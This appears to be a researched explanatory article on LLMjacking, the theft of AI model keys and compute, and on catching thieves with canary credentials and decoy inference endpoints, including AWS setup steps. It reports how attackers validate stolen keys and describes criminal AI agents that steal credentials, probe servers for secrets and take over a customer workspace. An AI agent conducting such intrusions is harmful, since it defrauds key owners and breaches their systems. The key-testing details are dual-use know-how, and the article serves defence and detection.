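# Canary credentials and decoy inference endpoints for detecting stolen AI keys and hijacked compute

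## Stolen model access and how a decoy reveals it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text or code, and sometimes makes images, in reply to instructions. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the most capable LLMs on their own computers and charge customers by the token, a short chunk of text. Running a model, known as inference, requires expensive hardware, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs), so access to it is worth stealing. LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to AI models, or their model servers, without permission. Thieves may use the model for their own work or sell the access to others, and the owner is billed for the usage.

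Owners can set two kinds of trap for such thieves. A canary credential, also called a honeytoken or canary token, is a fake or powerless key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and it raises an alert when someone does. A decoy endpoint, or inference honeypot, is a fake model server that serves no real users and records everyone who contacts it. Neither trap keeps thieves out, but both are meant to help the owner detect them early.

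### Keys, accounts, servers and gateways

A provider key is a secret string that a model company issues to a customer. The customer's program sends the key with every request, and the company charges the account linked to it. In *LLMjacking*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) compares the key to a credit card number because anyone who holds it can spend on the account. Owners can often cap a key's spending and sometimes restrict it to certain network addresses, but a key without such limits works for anyone.

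Developers leave keys in apps, scripts and configuration files that they publish. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, searched VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking, for strings in the format of the major providers' keys. The search found 647 different keys, most of them in Android apps. About 99.5% no longer worked, and Fishbein takes this as a sign that providers scan the same files and revoke the keys they find. Most of the files were old, though, so the figure is a poor guide to recent leaks. Infostealers, malware that copies passwords and keys from an infected computer, give attackers newer credentials. Okta, which sells login systems, examined data taken from 5,871 infected machines and posted free on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. It found 24 provider keys that still worked and thousands of unexpired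 session tokens, which let a website recognise a user who has already logged in.

A cloud credential is a key to an account at a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. It usually grants broader access than a provider key. Depending on its permissions, the holder may be able to read files, start GPU machines, or call models through the cloud company's own service, such as Bedrock at AWS. Thieves find these credentials in the same places as provider keys, and on web servers they have broken into. An old key that was harmless can also become dangerous. Google long used a single key format for several purposes, and Tom's Hardware, citing the firm Truffle Security, reported that keys that once only identified a project start to work for Google's Gemini models when someone activates Gemini in that project.

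An inference endpoint is a network address that accepts prompts and returns a model's output. Model companies run the busiest ones, but anyone with a GPU can download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and serve it with free software such as Ollama, vLLM or llama.cpp. A thief often needs no key to use these self-hosted endpoints. vLLM requires one only if the operator starts it with a particular option, and Ollama and the llama.cpp server require none by default. Ollama initially accepts requests only from programs on its own machine, but operators commonly change one setting so that a second computer can reach it. If the machine faces the internet, that change lets anyone reach it. Fishbein and a fellow researcher scanned roughly 4,500 hosts running eleven such programs and found open instances of every program, including 59% of the llama.cpp servers.

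A gateway is a server that holds an organisation's provider keys and passes its requests on to several model companies. Individual programs need no provider keys, but a single break-in to the gateway exposes every key it holds. Fishbein's scan found gateways built in the style of the open-source program LiteLLM, and all of them listed their models to anyone who asked. One offered 35 models from several companies. If such a gateway also accepts prompts from strangers, they can spend the operator's money without seeing a key.

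Attackers can use gateway software itself to steal credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM's developers accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May 2026 and took the file down, but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used it to take control of the project's code and release a version that stole credentials from users' machines. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times, and within hours the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials on Amazon's models.

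### From a web server to a $60 subscription

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking on 6 May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an intrusion that began on a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The intruders took cloud credentials from the system and looked for Anthropic's Claude models in the victim's AWS account. They first sent a request with an impossible length limit, minus one token, and read the error that came back. An error about the limit meant that the credentials could reach the model, while a refusal of access would have meant that they could not. A validation call is a small, cheap request like this one, which a thief makes to find out whether a key works and what it can reach.

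The intruders also checked whether the account was recording prompts. Their script could test credentials for ten different AI services, and some of their traffic had the signature of OAI Reverse Proxy, a program that puts many accounts behind one address and hides the underlying keys from its users. Brucato inferred from this that they meant to sell access.

In the same post, Brucato estimated the worst-case cost from prices and quotas rather than from a victim's bill. Claude 2 then cost an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, and AWS let a customer process 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. A thief using the full quota in four regions would cost the owner $46,080 a day (500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4).

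Real bills of that size followed. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in model requests during July 2024. Sysdig's definition of LLMjacking now includes exposed endpoints as well as stolen credentials. By January 2026, according to Techzine, criminals were making money from hijacked infrastructure through a marketplace named silver.inc. Companies that host tools and servers for AI developers then suffered a series of break-ins. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted at least nine that disclosed incidents in October 2026, added three more by 3 November, and linked the series to LLMjacking at scale.

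The most detailed evidence on cost is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November and based on casework by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had handled several cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transport, across the Americas and Asia-Pacific. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before the thieves lost access. Victims who call in Mandiant are presumably hit harder than most, so these figures are better evidence of how large losses can get than of how large they usually are.

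Several victims had never used the AI service they were billed for. The thieves had switched on Bedrock or the Gemini service themselves, so a company that buys no AI can still be a victim. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, got in through a misconfigured key for a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The group tried to create more keys and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around usage limits. Sugue (2026) adds in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that this attacker also watched the cloud company's billing page to see what the victim was paying.

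Google also found that the trade had split between groups that break in and steal keys and groups that run what Google calls LLM Mixers. These gateways pool stolen keys, meter each subscriber's use and hide where the requests come from. One such service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and Google believes that it ran on stolen keys. The Russian trade journalist Antipov (2026) reports in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that one attacker in the case Google investigated sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and that Google estimates Jet Night put nearly $1 million of token costs on a single organisation. Covering that bill would take a month's subscription from some 16,000 customers, which helps explain how Jet Night could charge so little.

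### Why any use of a decoy is evidence

A stolen key is hard to detect in use because the credential is real and the provider serves the thief as it would the owner. A key with no rightful user removes that difficulty, since any use of it is unauthorized. The idea long predates LLMs. Security researcher Lance Spitzner described it in a July 2003 paper published by Symantec (2003). He started from an existing definition of a honeypot, a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource", and pointed out that the resource need not be a computer. It could be a credit card number, a database record or a login. He called these honeytokens, a term Augusto Paes de Barros had coined that year.

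Spitzner's standard example is a hospital that adds a medical record for a nonexistent patient called John F. Kennedy. To judge whether someone was allowed to open a real record, the hospital would need a full and current list of who may see what, covering possibly millions of records and hundreds of staff. It needs no such list for the Kennedy record, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it.

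Spitzner wrote that access to a honeytoken "most likely" means unauthorised activity. He allowed that a confused employee might have opened the wrong file, and advised using other tools to establish intent. The same caution applies to a planted AI key, because a curious colleague might try it.

In an April 2003 press article circulated on the Information Security News mailing list, the hacker Adrian Lamo dismissed honeytokens as "old-school security". He said he went only after information that he knew other people often sought, and ran credit checks to make sure that the Social Security numbers he found were real. Spitzner answered that the credit check should make no difference, because the alarm should go off anyway. For AI keys, Spitzner's argument about checking is the stronger one, because a validation call is already a use of the key, so a thief who tests a canary credential can set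 off the alert. Lamo's other habit is harder to counter, because a thief who takes only keys he has seen in use will ignore a canary.

The usual alternative is to watch the real keys for anomalies. This needs a baseline of how many requests the organisation normally makes, to which models, from where and at what hours. A new project has no baseline, and a project whose use varies widely from week to week has only a rough one. Someone must also set the threshold for an alarm. If it is too low, staff get too many false alarms, and if it is too high, a thief can spend a good deal before anyone looks. *HoneyTokens*, a mailing-list post by Spitzner from February 2003, contrasts 5,000 alerts a day from ordinary detection with five or ten from a honeypot, though these figures are illustrative, not measured.

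Even very steady usage may not protect a key's owner from a large bill. Tom's Hardware reported that a small company's stolen Gemini key generated $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, more than 450 times the account's usual monthly spending of about $180. Another Google Cloud customer received a bill of $18,000 despite having set a budget of $7. Other misuse is too small to stand out. Google found thieves testing stolen keys with requests for a single token of output, and David notes that the victims' detection tools missed these sweeps. If the stolen key is a canary credential, one such request is enough to reveal the theft.

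This sensitivity comes with narrow coverage. A canary credential detects only a thief who happens to pick it up and try it, while usage monitoring can cover every real key. Spitzner said explicitly that honeypots add to other detection and do not replace it. The two approaches overlap when a service is unused. If an organisation has never used Bedrock, nobody there has a reason to switch it on, so the dormant service works much like the Kennedy record. Sugue reports that Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident.

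### Which decoy detects which thief

Another example in the Symantec paper combines a planted credential with a fake server. The defender puts an email in the finance chief's mailbox, supposedly from the help desk, with a login and password for the company's financial database. The address in the email leads to a honeypot. Any connection to the honeypot is suspicious, and use of the planted login almost certainly means that the person has read the finance chief's mail. If each executive's mailbox contains a different login, the login used at the honeypot shows which mailbox was read.

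The decoys for AI access likewise detect different kinds of intruder. A canary credential in a configuration file or code repository detects someone who has read it, but only once that person tries to use it. Its use is evidence of a leak or a break-in, and the owner should presume that the thief also has the real keys stored in the same place. The credential does not detect someone who scans the internet for unprotected Ollama servers and has never seen the organisation's files.

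A decoy endpoint on an open port (a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections) detects that second person, who may not have stolen anything. His visit shows what people who hunt for model servers look for and what they do when they find one, but it is very weak evidence that the decoy's owner has lost a secret. The exception is a decoy inside a private network, which outsiders should not be able to reach, so a stranger who contacts it is probably already inside the network.

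A decoy that requires a key can also detect someone who holds one. The defender can plant a canary credential together with the decoy's address, as Spitzner did with the email, and a caller who presents that credential has read the file it was in. A caller with some other key may be guessing, or may have stolen it from somebody else. The decoy also logs any key a thief tries there, so the defender learns of the attempt. If the thief tried a made-up OpenAI key at OpenAI instead, OpenAI would reject it without notifying the defender.

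## What thieves do with a key in its first minutes

A thief who finds a key in a file doesn't know whether the owner has revoked it, whether it has permission to call models, or whether the account behind it still has credit. Thieves therefore tend to test a key before they use or sell it. They check that it is active, list the models it can reach and send a short prompt, though some skip a step or change the order. A canary credential has to raise its alert during these tests, because a thief can't go on to use a key that is fake or has no permissions.

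Most of the evidence on how thieves test stolen keys comes from AWS credentials, which researchers can easily plant and monitor. There is much less evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

### Testing a key on Amazon Bedrock

*Emerging Threat Trends* (O RLY CYBER, 2026) summarises a study by the monitoring software company Datadog of how thieves test exposed AWS keys for access to Bedrock. On credential-harvesting platforms such as KMON_NOC, the tests begin with the GetCallerIdentity call, which returns the account number and the name of the user or role that the credential belongs to. Every valid credential can make this call, whatever its permissions, so if AWS rejects the call, the key doesn't work.

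The software then requests lists of Bedrock's models and inference profiles, which are settings that route requests for a model across AWS regions. It repeats both requests in several regions because the available models differ by region. The credential may not have permission to call every listed model, so the software finally sends a real prompt, often just "ping", with the reply capped at four tokens. Converse is the preferred interface for this because it accepts the same request format for every model, which makes it easier for a script to try many of them. The alternative, InvokeModel, requires a different format for each model family.

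Some tools also look up an account's credits to estimate the account's value. They favour Anthropic's Claude models and watch for an error about missing "use case details". Amazon asks customers to submit these details in a form before they first use Claude, so a thief who sees the error knows that the form is missing and that the key may still be usable. The intruders Sysdig described in 2024 sent a deliberately invalid request and read the error it returned. A four-token prompt costs slightly more, but it also proves that the model answers.

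Some attackers examine the account before they try to generate text. Researchers at Entro, a company that protects keys and other machine credentials, posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin, with permissions too narrow to run a model (Cabra, *LLMjacking in the Wild*). One attacker began by checking what the account had been spending. Another requested the list of available models nine times in a row. After these checks, the attackers made hundreds of attempts to generate text with various models.

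None of them called GetCallerIdentity. Cabra suggests that they avoided it because defenders watch for it. That is possible, but a query about spending or models also shows whether the key works, so the thieves may not have needed the identity check. Cabra also takes requests that appeared to come from Firefox as a sign of people working by hand. This is weak evidence, because a program can identify itself as any browser.

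Defenders can also monitor their real keys for attempts to survey the available models. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key* describes a rule that searches CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, for unauthorised attempts to discover Bedrock models. The rule will miss a thief who sends a prompt without first looking for models.

### From a decoy web server to Bedrock in ten seconds

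Bob Rudis (hrbrmstr) recorded one such thief in August and September 2026 and described it in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*. He and Glenn Thorpe run a small fleet of honeypot sensors, some of which were disguised as developers' workstations. The sensors offered visitors .env files, plain-text files that commonly hold programs' passwords and keys. These files contained AWS canary credentials from a service called Tracebit Community. The sensors created the credentials as visitors collected them, so the creation time was also the time of theft.

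The thief worked from machines rented from Google Cloud in Asia, Europe and the United States. Each run began with a request for a made-up address containing the words "aws_leak_probe", which hrbrmstr calls a canary detector. A server that returned credentials even for a nonexistent file would presumably have given itself away. The thief's software then worked through a list of places where developers keep keys:

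- general files of secrets, including .env and .aws/credentials
- files named after a model company, such as .env.openai, .env.anthropic and openai.json
- a credential file in Anthropic's configuration folder
- the settings files of the AI tools Claude, Cursor and Aider (.claude.json, .cursor/mcp.json and .aider.conf.yml)

This list is the clearest sign in the study that the thief specifically wanted access to AI models. Someone looking for cloud credentials in general would have little reason to know where Aider keeps its settings.

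The software also disguised its requests by varying the user-agent, a line of text that tells a web server which program is making the request. In each run the thief used between 43 and 473 different user-agents, mixing out-of-date browsers with AI companies' web crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and xAI's GrokBot. This made one scan look like many visitors, and could get it past a site that admits known crawlers by name. GrokBot appeared in every run, even in requests for credential files. A single lookup can expose the fake GrokBot, because xAI publishes the addresses that the real one uses, and the Google Cloud machine's address is not among them.

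On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from one fake workstation. Ten seconds after the credentials were issued, it made 19 Converse calls to Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest text model. AWS refused all 19 because the canary credentials had a policy that denies all requests. The account of this episode does not include an identity check or a listing of models before the prompts.

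On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took a credential and ten seconds later ran the same test, a single call to Nova Micro, which AWS also refused. The machine does not appear in the fleet's own logs, but those logs end twenty minutes before the theft, so it may have visited a sensor without being recorded.

A second operator, whose campaign hrbrmstr identifies as Bucklog, showed no interest in models. It tested credentials from rented Amazon machines, using different addresses from the ones that had collected them. In one second it made 34 calls to look up the account's email sending limits and text message settings. In each burst, one identity check succeeded and AWS refused every other call. That success probably helped convince the thief that the credential was real.

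The first thief's reason for choosing Nova Micro is less certain. He may have been testing the key before selling it, looking for cheap text in bulk, or finding out what else the credential could reach. Every call failed, so nobody saw what he would have done next. hrbrmstr also couldn't tell whether the Google Cloud machines belonged to one person or to several people using the same software, so the ten-second interval, though precise, may describe only one tool.

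### The machine that tests the key may not be the one that took it

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports measurements from a larger variety of thieves. For five days in May, the researchers ran a server that looked like part of an AI system and planted six AWS canary credentials on it. An outside service reported when anyone used the credentials. In six cases, the first test came 30 to 105 seconds after the theft, and in four of those it came in under 90 seconds. In a seventh case it came after 37 minutes, possibly because the stolen credential waited in a queue.

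In the first case, a machine requested 1,139 different files in 19 seconds and found the .env file among them. A neighbouring machine with different software used the credential at most 48 seconds later. In another case, the same machine took the credential and tested it 74 seconds later, starting with the identity check. Over the next six minutes, it tried the account's file storage, email and notification services.

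The testers in the other four cases never contacted the decoy server. One thief took a credential from it, and 30 seconds later a machine on an unrelated network used that credential. Three others took credentials that a group of machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud then tested. None of the 7,708 requests in the server's logs came from these testers, so the researchers would not have known about them without the canary alerts. CyberDesserts infers that the credentials moved through some shared channel, such as a database or a marketplace, but did not observe the transfer.

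The exact times make the link between each theft and test look more certain than it is. Only two of the six planted credentials were used, both in .env files, and 33 addresses requested a file of that name, so several thieves must have held the same credential. When the address that tested a credential differed from the one that collected it, the researchers had to match them largely by time. An earlier visitor might have passed the credential on, in which case the real delay was longer. The 74-second case is more certain because the same address collected and tested the credential. Giving each visitor a different credential, as the Rudis sensors did, avoids most of this uncertainty.

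Regardless of the pairing, the Azure machines came back in bursts hours apart, and the last burst came at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts had taken the server down. Taking a leaked file offline therefore does not stop thieves from using copies they already have.

CyberDesserts found the thieves checking access to storage, email and notifications. It describes no test of Bedrock, although the server looked like AI infrastructure. Someone who steals an AWS credential from an AI project may want to send spam rather than run models. Five days of data from one server can't show how common either motive is, but a canary that detected only model calls would have missed every theft described in the study.

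### From publication to use or resale

Thieves first tested Entro's keys an average of 17 minutes after Entro published them, and nine minutes at the fastest. These delays are longer than those Rudis and CyberDesserts found, but they include the time thieves needed to find the keys. Rudis and CyberDesserts measured from the moment a thief took the credential.

How quickly thieves use a leaked key depends heavily on where the owner publishes it. *We leaked 75 AWS keys* describes an experiment in which researchers made private code repositories public. The first use of a key came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight. Researchers at Stony Brook University planted keys in 300 container images, which are packages of software ready to run, and uploaded them to public libraries. Markovic (2026) reports in *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*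 that someone found and abused one of the AWS keys within 7.86 seconds of its image going live.

| Experiment | What the clock measures | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr | Theft to first Bedrock call | 10 seconds, in two episodes |
| CyberDesserts | Theft to first AWS call | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| Stony Brook, in Markovic | Publication to first abuse | 7.86 seconds for one AWS key |
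| *We leaked 75 AWS keys* | Publication to first use | 6 minutes at the earliest |
| Entro, in Cabra | Publication to first use | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |

Thieves who test a key quickly may still wait to spend from it. The Stony Brook images also contained OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Heaton (2026) reports in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* that the OpenAI keys were inactive for weeks before someone used up the balance in less than 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves check such keys and hold them until they can resell them. Every AI key that was drained had unrestricted permissions.

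Most of the parties in *We leaked 75 AWS keys* only confirmed, repeatedly, that the key still worked, and just one examined the account behind it. This pattern fits resale, because a reseller has good reason to keep checking a key that its owner can revoke at any time. Heaton reports that Jet Night, the $60 subscription service, has admitted to outages on its public channel, and that Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks they occur when victims revoke the stolen keys behind it. Not every check is hostile, since AWS itself was one of the parties that checked the 75 keys.

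Other thieves use a working credential themselves. Sysdig investigated an intruder who found test credentials in public storage, alongside data for AI models. The intruder then gained wider permissions and moved through 19 AWS identities. The victim paid for the intruder's use of Bedrock models and for GPU machines on which the intruder meant to train a model.

### Intruders that use AI agents

Some thieves now leave the whole sequence to AI agents, programs that work through a task by prompting a model repeatedly. Amazon caught several of these agents with MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy sensors. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the sensors received requests from agents built on ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool, and that the requests included the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns. Heaton adds that the sensors were imitating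 AI services. The agents were most likely using the decoys as their model, since an agent sends its working memory to the model with each prompt.

The notes showed that agents in the largest campaign stole AI keys and then ran on them while looking for more. Heaton reports that they graded each key on whether it worked and what it could reach, and rated any key that had been public for more than 30 days as low value. They concentrated on gateways such as LiteLLM and tried LiteLLM's default master key. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the evidence comes from decoys rather than a victim's investigation, and that little is known about the effect on victims.

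Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, described another agent in early December 2026, as reported in Markovic (2026), *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*. The attacker wanted AWS credentials that would give access to Bedrock. In late October the attacker opened a few disposable accounts and looked around quietly. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, roughly 60 a second, and two smaller bursts followed the next day.

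In many of these requests, the agent tried to trick Perplexity's servers into contacting the internal AWS service that hands out credentials to machines. It also guessed at the names of configuration and secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage. Over 14 hours, AWS logged 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 names. The attacker used over 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses to avoid being blocked, but Perplexity says every attempt to reach credentials, internal services or other users' data failed.

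The attacker had left files publicly accessible on its server, and Perplexity read them during the attack. The agent ran on Cairn, an open-source framework that records findings as facts and assigns new tasks based on them. In one campaign, a single worker created 276 tasks in 19.5 hours. The agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but later tasks restarted 19 of them. Such an agent may well retry a canary credential that AWS has already refused.

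The files also showed that the agent had been more successful elsewhere. At one of two other companies, it found a customer's access token that someone had deleted from the code but not from its version history. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take control of that customer's workspace.

The agent never obtained a key at Perplexity, so the incident does not show how it would have tested one. Other cases suggest it would have been quick. Heaton reports a Microsoft investigation in which an agent took only five minutes to find a secret and copy data from the victim's key store. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that made 56 AWS calls in 141 milliseconds. A human thief might study a credential and grow suspicious before trying it, but software that grades keys by calling them has to use a key to assess it.

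### Designing for the first call

A canary credential should raise an alert on any use, because thieves start with different calls. KMON_NOC starts with the identity check, the thieves who used Entro's keys skipped it, the machine in Tokyo went straight to a prompt, and Bucklog asked about email. The first call may also be the only one, since a thief who gets only refusals has little reason to continue.

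The address in the alert belongs to the machine that tested the key, which may not be the one that stole it. The theft may still have happened on the web server even if the address is missing from its logs, as in four of the CyberDesserts cases. Blocking the address will not stop whoever took the file. Using a different credential in each place, as in Spitzner's mailbox example, shows which file leaked. Each credential should stay active after the owner removes its file, because later holders may keep testing it.

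A spending alarm is unlikely to detect any of this. When AWS refuses a call made with a canary key, there is no model usage to bill, and a successful test of a real key costs almost nothing. At the price Brucato used for Claude 2, $0.016 per thousand tokens, a dollar would pay for more than 6,000 ten-token tests. The bill starts to rise only when somebody uses the key for more than testing. For the OpenAI keys in the Stony Brook images, that happened weeks after the keys became public.

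## Making a canary credential

An AWS key is the easiest canary credential to make, because AWS logs most calls even when it refuses them. The owner can create a genuine key, give it no permissions, and still get an alert when a thief tries it. Keys from AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to turn into canaries, because the usage figures these companies show customers for each key don't include refused calls.

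### Building a canary key on AWS

The security company Thinkst has offered free AWS canary keys since 2017, but an owner can also make them without a vendor. The first step is to set up a separate AWS account that holds no data and runs no programs, so that a thief finds nothing to read if the owner later makes a mistake with permissions. GitGuardian (2022) recommends a dedicated account, and its free kit, ggcanary, automates most of the steps. The account should still belong to the owner's organisation, because an AWS key reveals which account issued it, and an unfamiliar account number would look odd among the organisation's own keys.

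In this account the owner creates an IAM user, AWS's term for an identity that can have its own long-lasting keys. The user's name appears in the log whenever someone uses the key, so Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* suggests including in it the name of the machine that will hold the key. The thief can also read the user's name, so it should contain nothing confidential.

Next comes a policy, which lists what the user may and may not do. For a canary it is short:

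```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

An explicit denial is useful even though a new IAM user has no permissions. A storage bucket or other resource can have its own policy that lets the user in, and a colleague may one day give the user a permission by mistake. The denial overrides both. Tracebit suggests repeating it in a service control policy, a rule that an organisation imposes on its accounts, in case someone removes the first one.

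The identity check still works. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, even an explicit denial doesn't block it, because the refusal would contain the same information.

Tracebit advises against permitting a few more calls to watch what the thief does with them, because the risk outweighs what the owner would learn. In a canary meant to catch LLMjacking, the obvious call to permit would be to one cheap model, but that would give the thief a working key to use or sell.

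When the owner creates the key, AWS returns an access key ID, which works like a username, and a secret, which works like a password. Before planting them, the owner should record the ID, the exact file or system they will go into, who has access to that location, and the date. Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) warns that "nothing sucks more than knowing a token is tripped" without remembering where it was. The record doesn't need to include the secret, and it should be stored away from the machines it covers, because anyone who reads it learns which keys to avoid.

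The last part is the alert. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the calls, and the owner sets up a "trail" that copies the entries to storage or a monitoring service. A rule or small program then looks for the canary user's name and sends a message. CloudTrail delivers only the events that match the trail's settings, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. A trail that keeps only calls that change something would miss an identity check or a request for a list of models, so the owner's trail should include read-only calls. It should also cover every region, since thieves try several. The rule should match any call by the canary user, whatever the service.

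Then the owner should test that using a canary triggers an alert. ggcanary includes a script that uses a canary to request a list of the account's storage buckets. AWS should return "Access Denied", and the alert should arrive a few minutes later.

### What the alert contains and when it arrives

The thief sees a key in the normal format, an account number and a username, and then gets refusals. The defender's log records the time of the call, the service and function the thief tried, the network address the call came from and some details of the program that made it. The log can't show when the thief took the key.

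AWS currently says CloudTrail delivers logs within an average of about five minutes of a call, but doesn't guarantee this. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of log deliveries to storage in the accounts of Tracebit, which sells canaries. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours.

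The average delay is a poor estimate for a canary account. Cox found that in a region with very little activity, nearly every event took exactly five minutes to arrive. He suspects that CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer at the first event and delivers everything collected when the timer runs out. In a busy account, most events join a batch whose timer is already running. A thief's call to an account used only for canaries will usually start a new batch, so the owner should expect a delay of about five minutes. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* gives a range of 2 to 30 minutes for its alerts.

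The thief who tested a key ten seconds after taking it had therefore finished long before any such alert could arrive, and he could have tested the neighbouring secrets in the same minute. The owner can still act in time if a thief waits before exploiting or selling what he stole.

CloudTrail also omits a few AWS calls and records others only if the owner turns on extra logging. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a backup that uses a separate AWS report on when each key was last used. A program compares the report with the log and sends an alert if the report shows a more recent use. AWS produces the report at most once every four hours, and it gives only the time and the service, with no network address. Thinkst regards a use that appears only in this report as a stronger signal, because it suggests that the thief was trying not to leave a trace. Anyone who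 builds canaries without a vendor should schedule the same comparison.

### One key for each place

An alert identifies a key, and the owner can use the register to trace it to a location only if the key was stored in one place. An owner who copies the same key into 40 code repositories has to investigate all 40 after an alert. McDaniel's *Who Goes There?* recommends one canary for each repository or environment.

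Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the company, which makes monitoring software, keeps an AWS canary among the secrets that all its repositories share and another in each repository. The shared canary detects a leak from any repository, and the individual ones identify which repository leaked. In April 2025 an intruder exploited a faulty automated workflow on GitHub, copied secrets and checked them with TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds credentials and tests whether they work. TruffleHog's identity check on a canary triggered an alert, and the canary's location led staff to the entry point. Grafana Labs credits the canaries with containing the intrusion within minutes of the alert, although the intruder accessed secrets in five public repositories.

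Giving each reader a different key can narrow the search further. If ten contractors each get a copy of a configuration file with its own canary, the key that gets used identifies whose copy leaked. That contractor may not have leaked it, because someone may have stolen the file from their laptop. A web server can even create a new key for every visitor, as hrbrmstr's sensors did.

This takes a lot of keys. An AWS account allows 5,000 IAM users with two active keys each, or 10,000 keys. ggcanary has a limit of 5,000 canaries, and Thinkst's *Enabling automatic AWS API Key Canarytoken expiry* gives a default of 100,000 for its commercial customers.

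### What a short-lived key adds

A unique key shows where the theft happened, and a short-lived one also shows roughly when. AWS can issue temporary credentials that last up to 36 hours, so anyone who uses one must have obtained it within that time. Tracebit's *Short term vs long term canary credentials* contrasts this with a permanent key planted on a server three years ago. An alert from that key might mean that someone broke in yesterday or two years ago, or that whoever planted it left a copy in the machine's command history.

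Temporary credentials need software to renew them, and AWS keeps no last-used record for them, so an unlogged call goes unnoticed. They also can't catch a thief who waits weeks before using them, as the thief who drained the Stony Brook OpenAI keys did. Tracebit, which sells short-lived canaries, argues that a visible expiry date makes attackers hurry. This may be true of attackers who check the date, but Tracebit's preference deserves some caution because of its commercial interest.

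An owner can get much of the same information from permanent keys by replacing them regularly and leaving the old ones active. Giving 100 places a new key every week takes 5,200 keys a year, which fits in one AWS account. If someone uses the week 12 key in week 30, they copied the week 12 version of the file. They may have copied it after week 12, from a backup or the repository's history, so the key gives only the earliest possible date. Temporary credentials suit laptops and build systems, where software can renew them automatically, while dated permanent keys suit static files.

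### Four ways to make a provider key report its use

An invented OpenAI key makes a poor canary on its own, because OpenAI rejects it without telling the owner. Owners can get around this in four ways.

#### A real key in an empty project

The owner can create a genuine key in a project that contains nothing else and check regularly whether anyone has used it. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes how the owner can choose which models the project may use, limit the rate of requests, restrict the key to particular functions and set a monthly spending limit. By default, reaching that limit only produces a warning. If the owner turns on "Enforce a hard limit", requests fail instead, though spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement isn't instantaneous.

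The deny-all approach that works on AWS may fail for OpenAI keys. OpenAI's *Usage* reference lists the data a customer can retrieve for each key, mainly counts of model requests and tokens. It has no field for the caller's network address or for refused calls. If the owner blocks the key from every model, a thief's attempt to use it may not appear in these figures. A request for the list of models may not appear either, since it uses no tokens.

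OpenAI's *API Keys* reference describes a second signal, the time the key was last used. It doesn't specify whether a refused call updates that time. The owner can test this before planting the key by making one successful call and one that OpenAI refuses, and checking the recorded time after each.

Until that test shows otherwise, the safer choice is to let the key call one cheap model, with a hard spending limit of a few dollars. The thief's first successful prompt then appears in the usage figures, which OpenAI can break down by minute. The drawback is that the thief briefly has a working key and can generate content under the owner's account.

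Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports token use by key and by minute. The figures usually appear within five minutes of a request, and a program may check them once a minute. An alert should therefore take about six minutes, close to the figure for AWS. The owner can filter the report by model, workspace (Anthropic's equivalent of a project) and several other properties, but not by the caller's address.

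Anthropic also offers an audit feed, but it leaves out inference, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform Compliance API*, so a thief who sends a prompt with a canary key won't appear in it. The feed does cover events such as sign-ins and administrative changes, which Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* says become available within a minute.

A Gemini key belongs to a Google Cloud project, and the owner would again use a project that holds nothing else. A working key is riskier here because a budget alone may not stop the spending, as the customer with the $18,000 bill found. Before planting the key, the owner should confirm that an enforced spending cap is in place, and make one successful and one refused call to see what Google records.

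With any of these companies, the program that checks whether the canary has been used needs an administrator's credentials, which are worth far more to a thief than the canary. Those credentials belong on a machine well away from the decoys.
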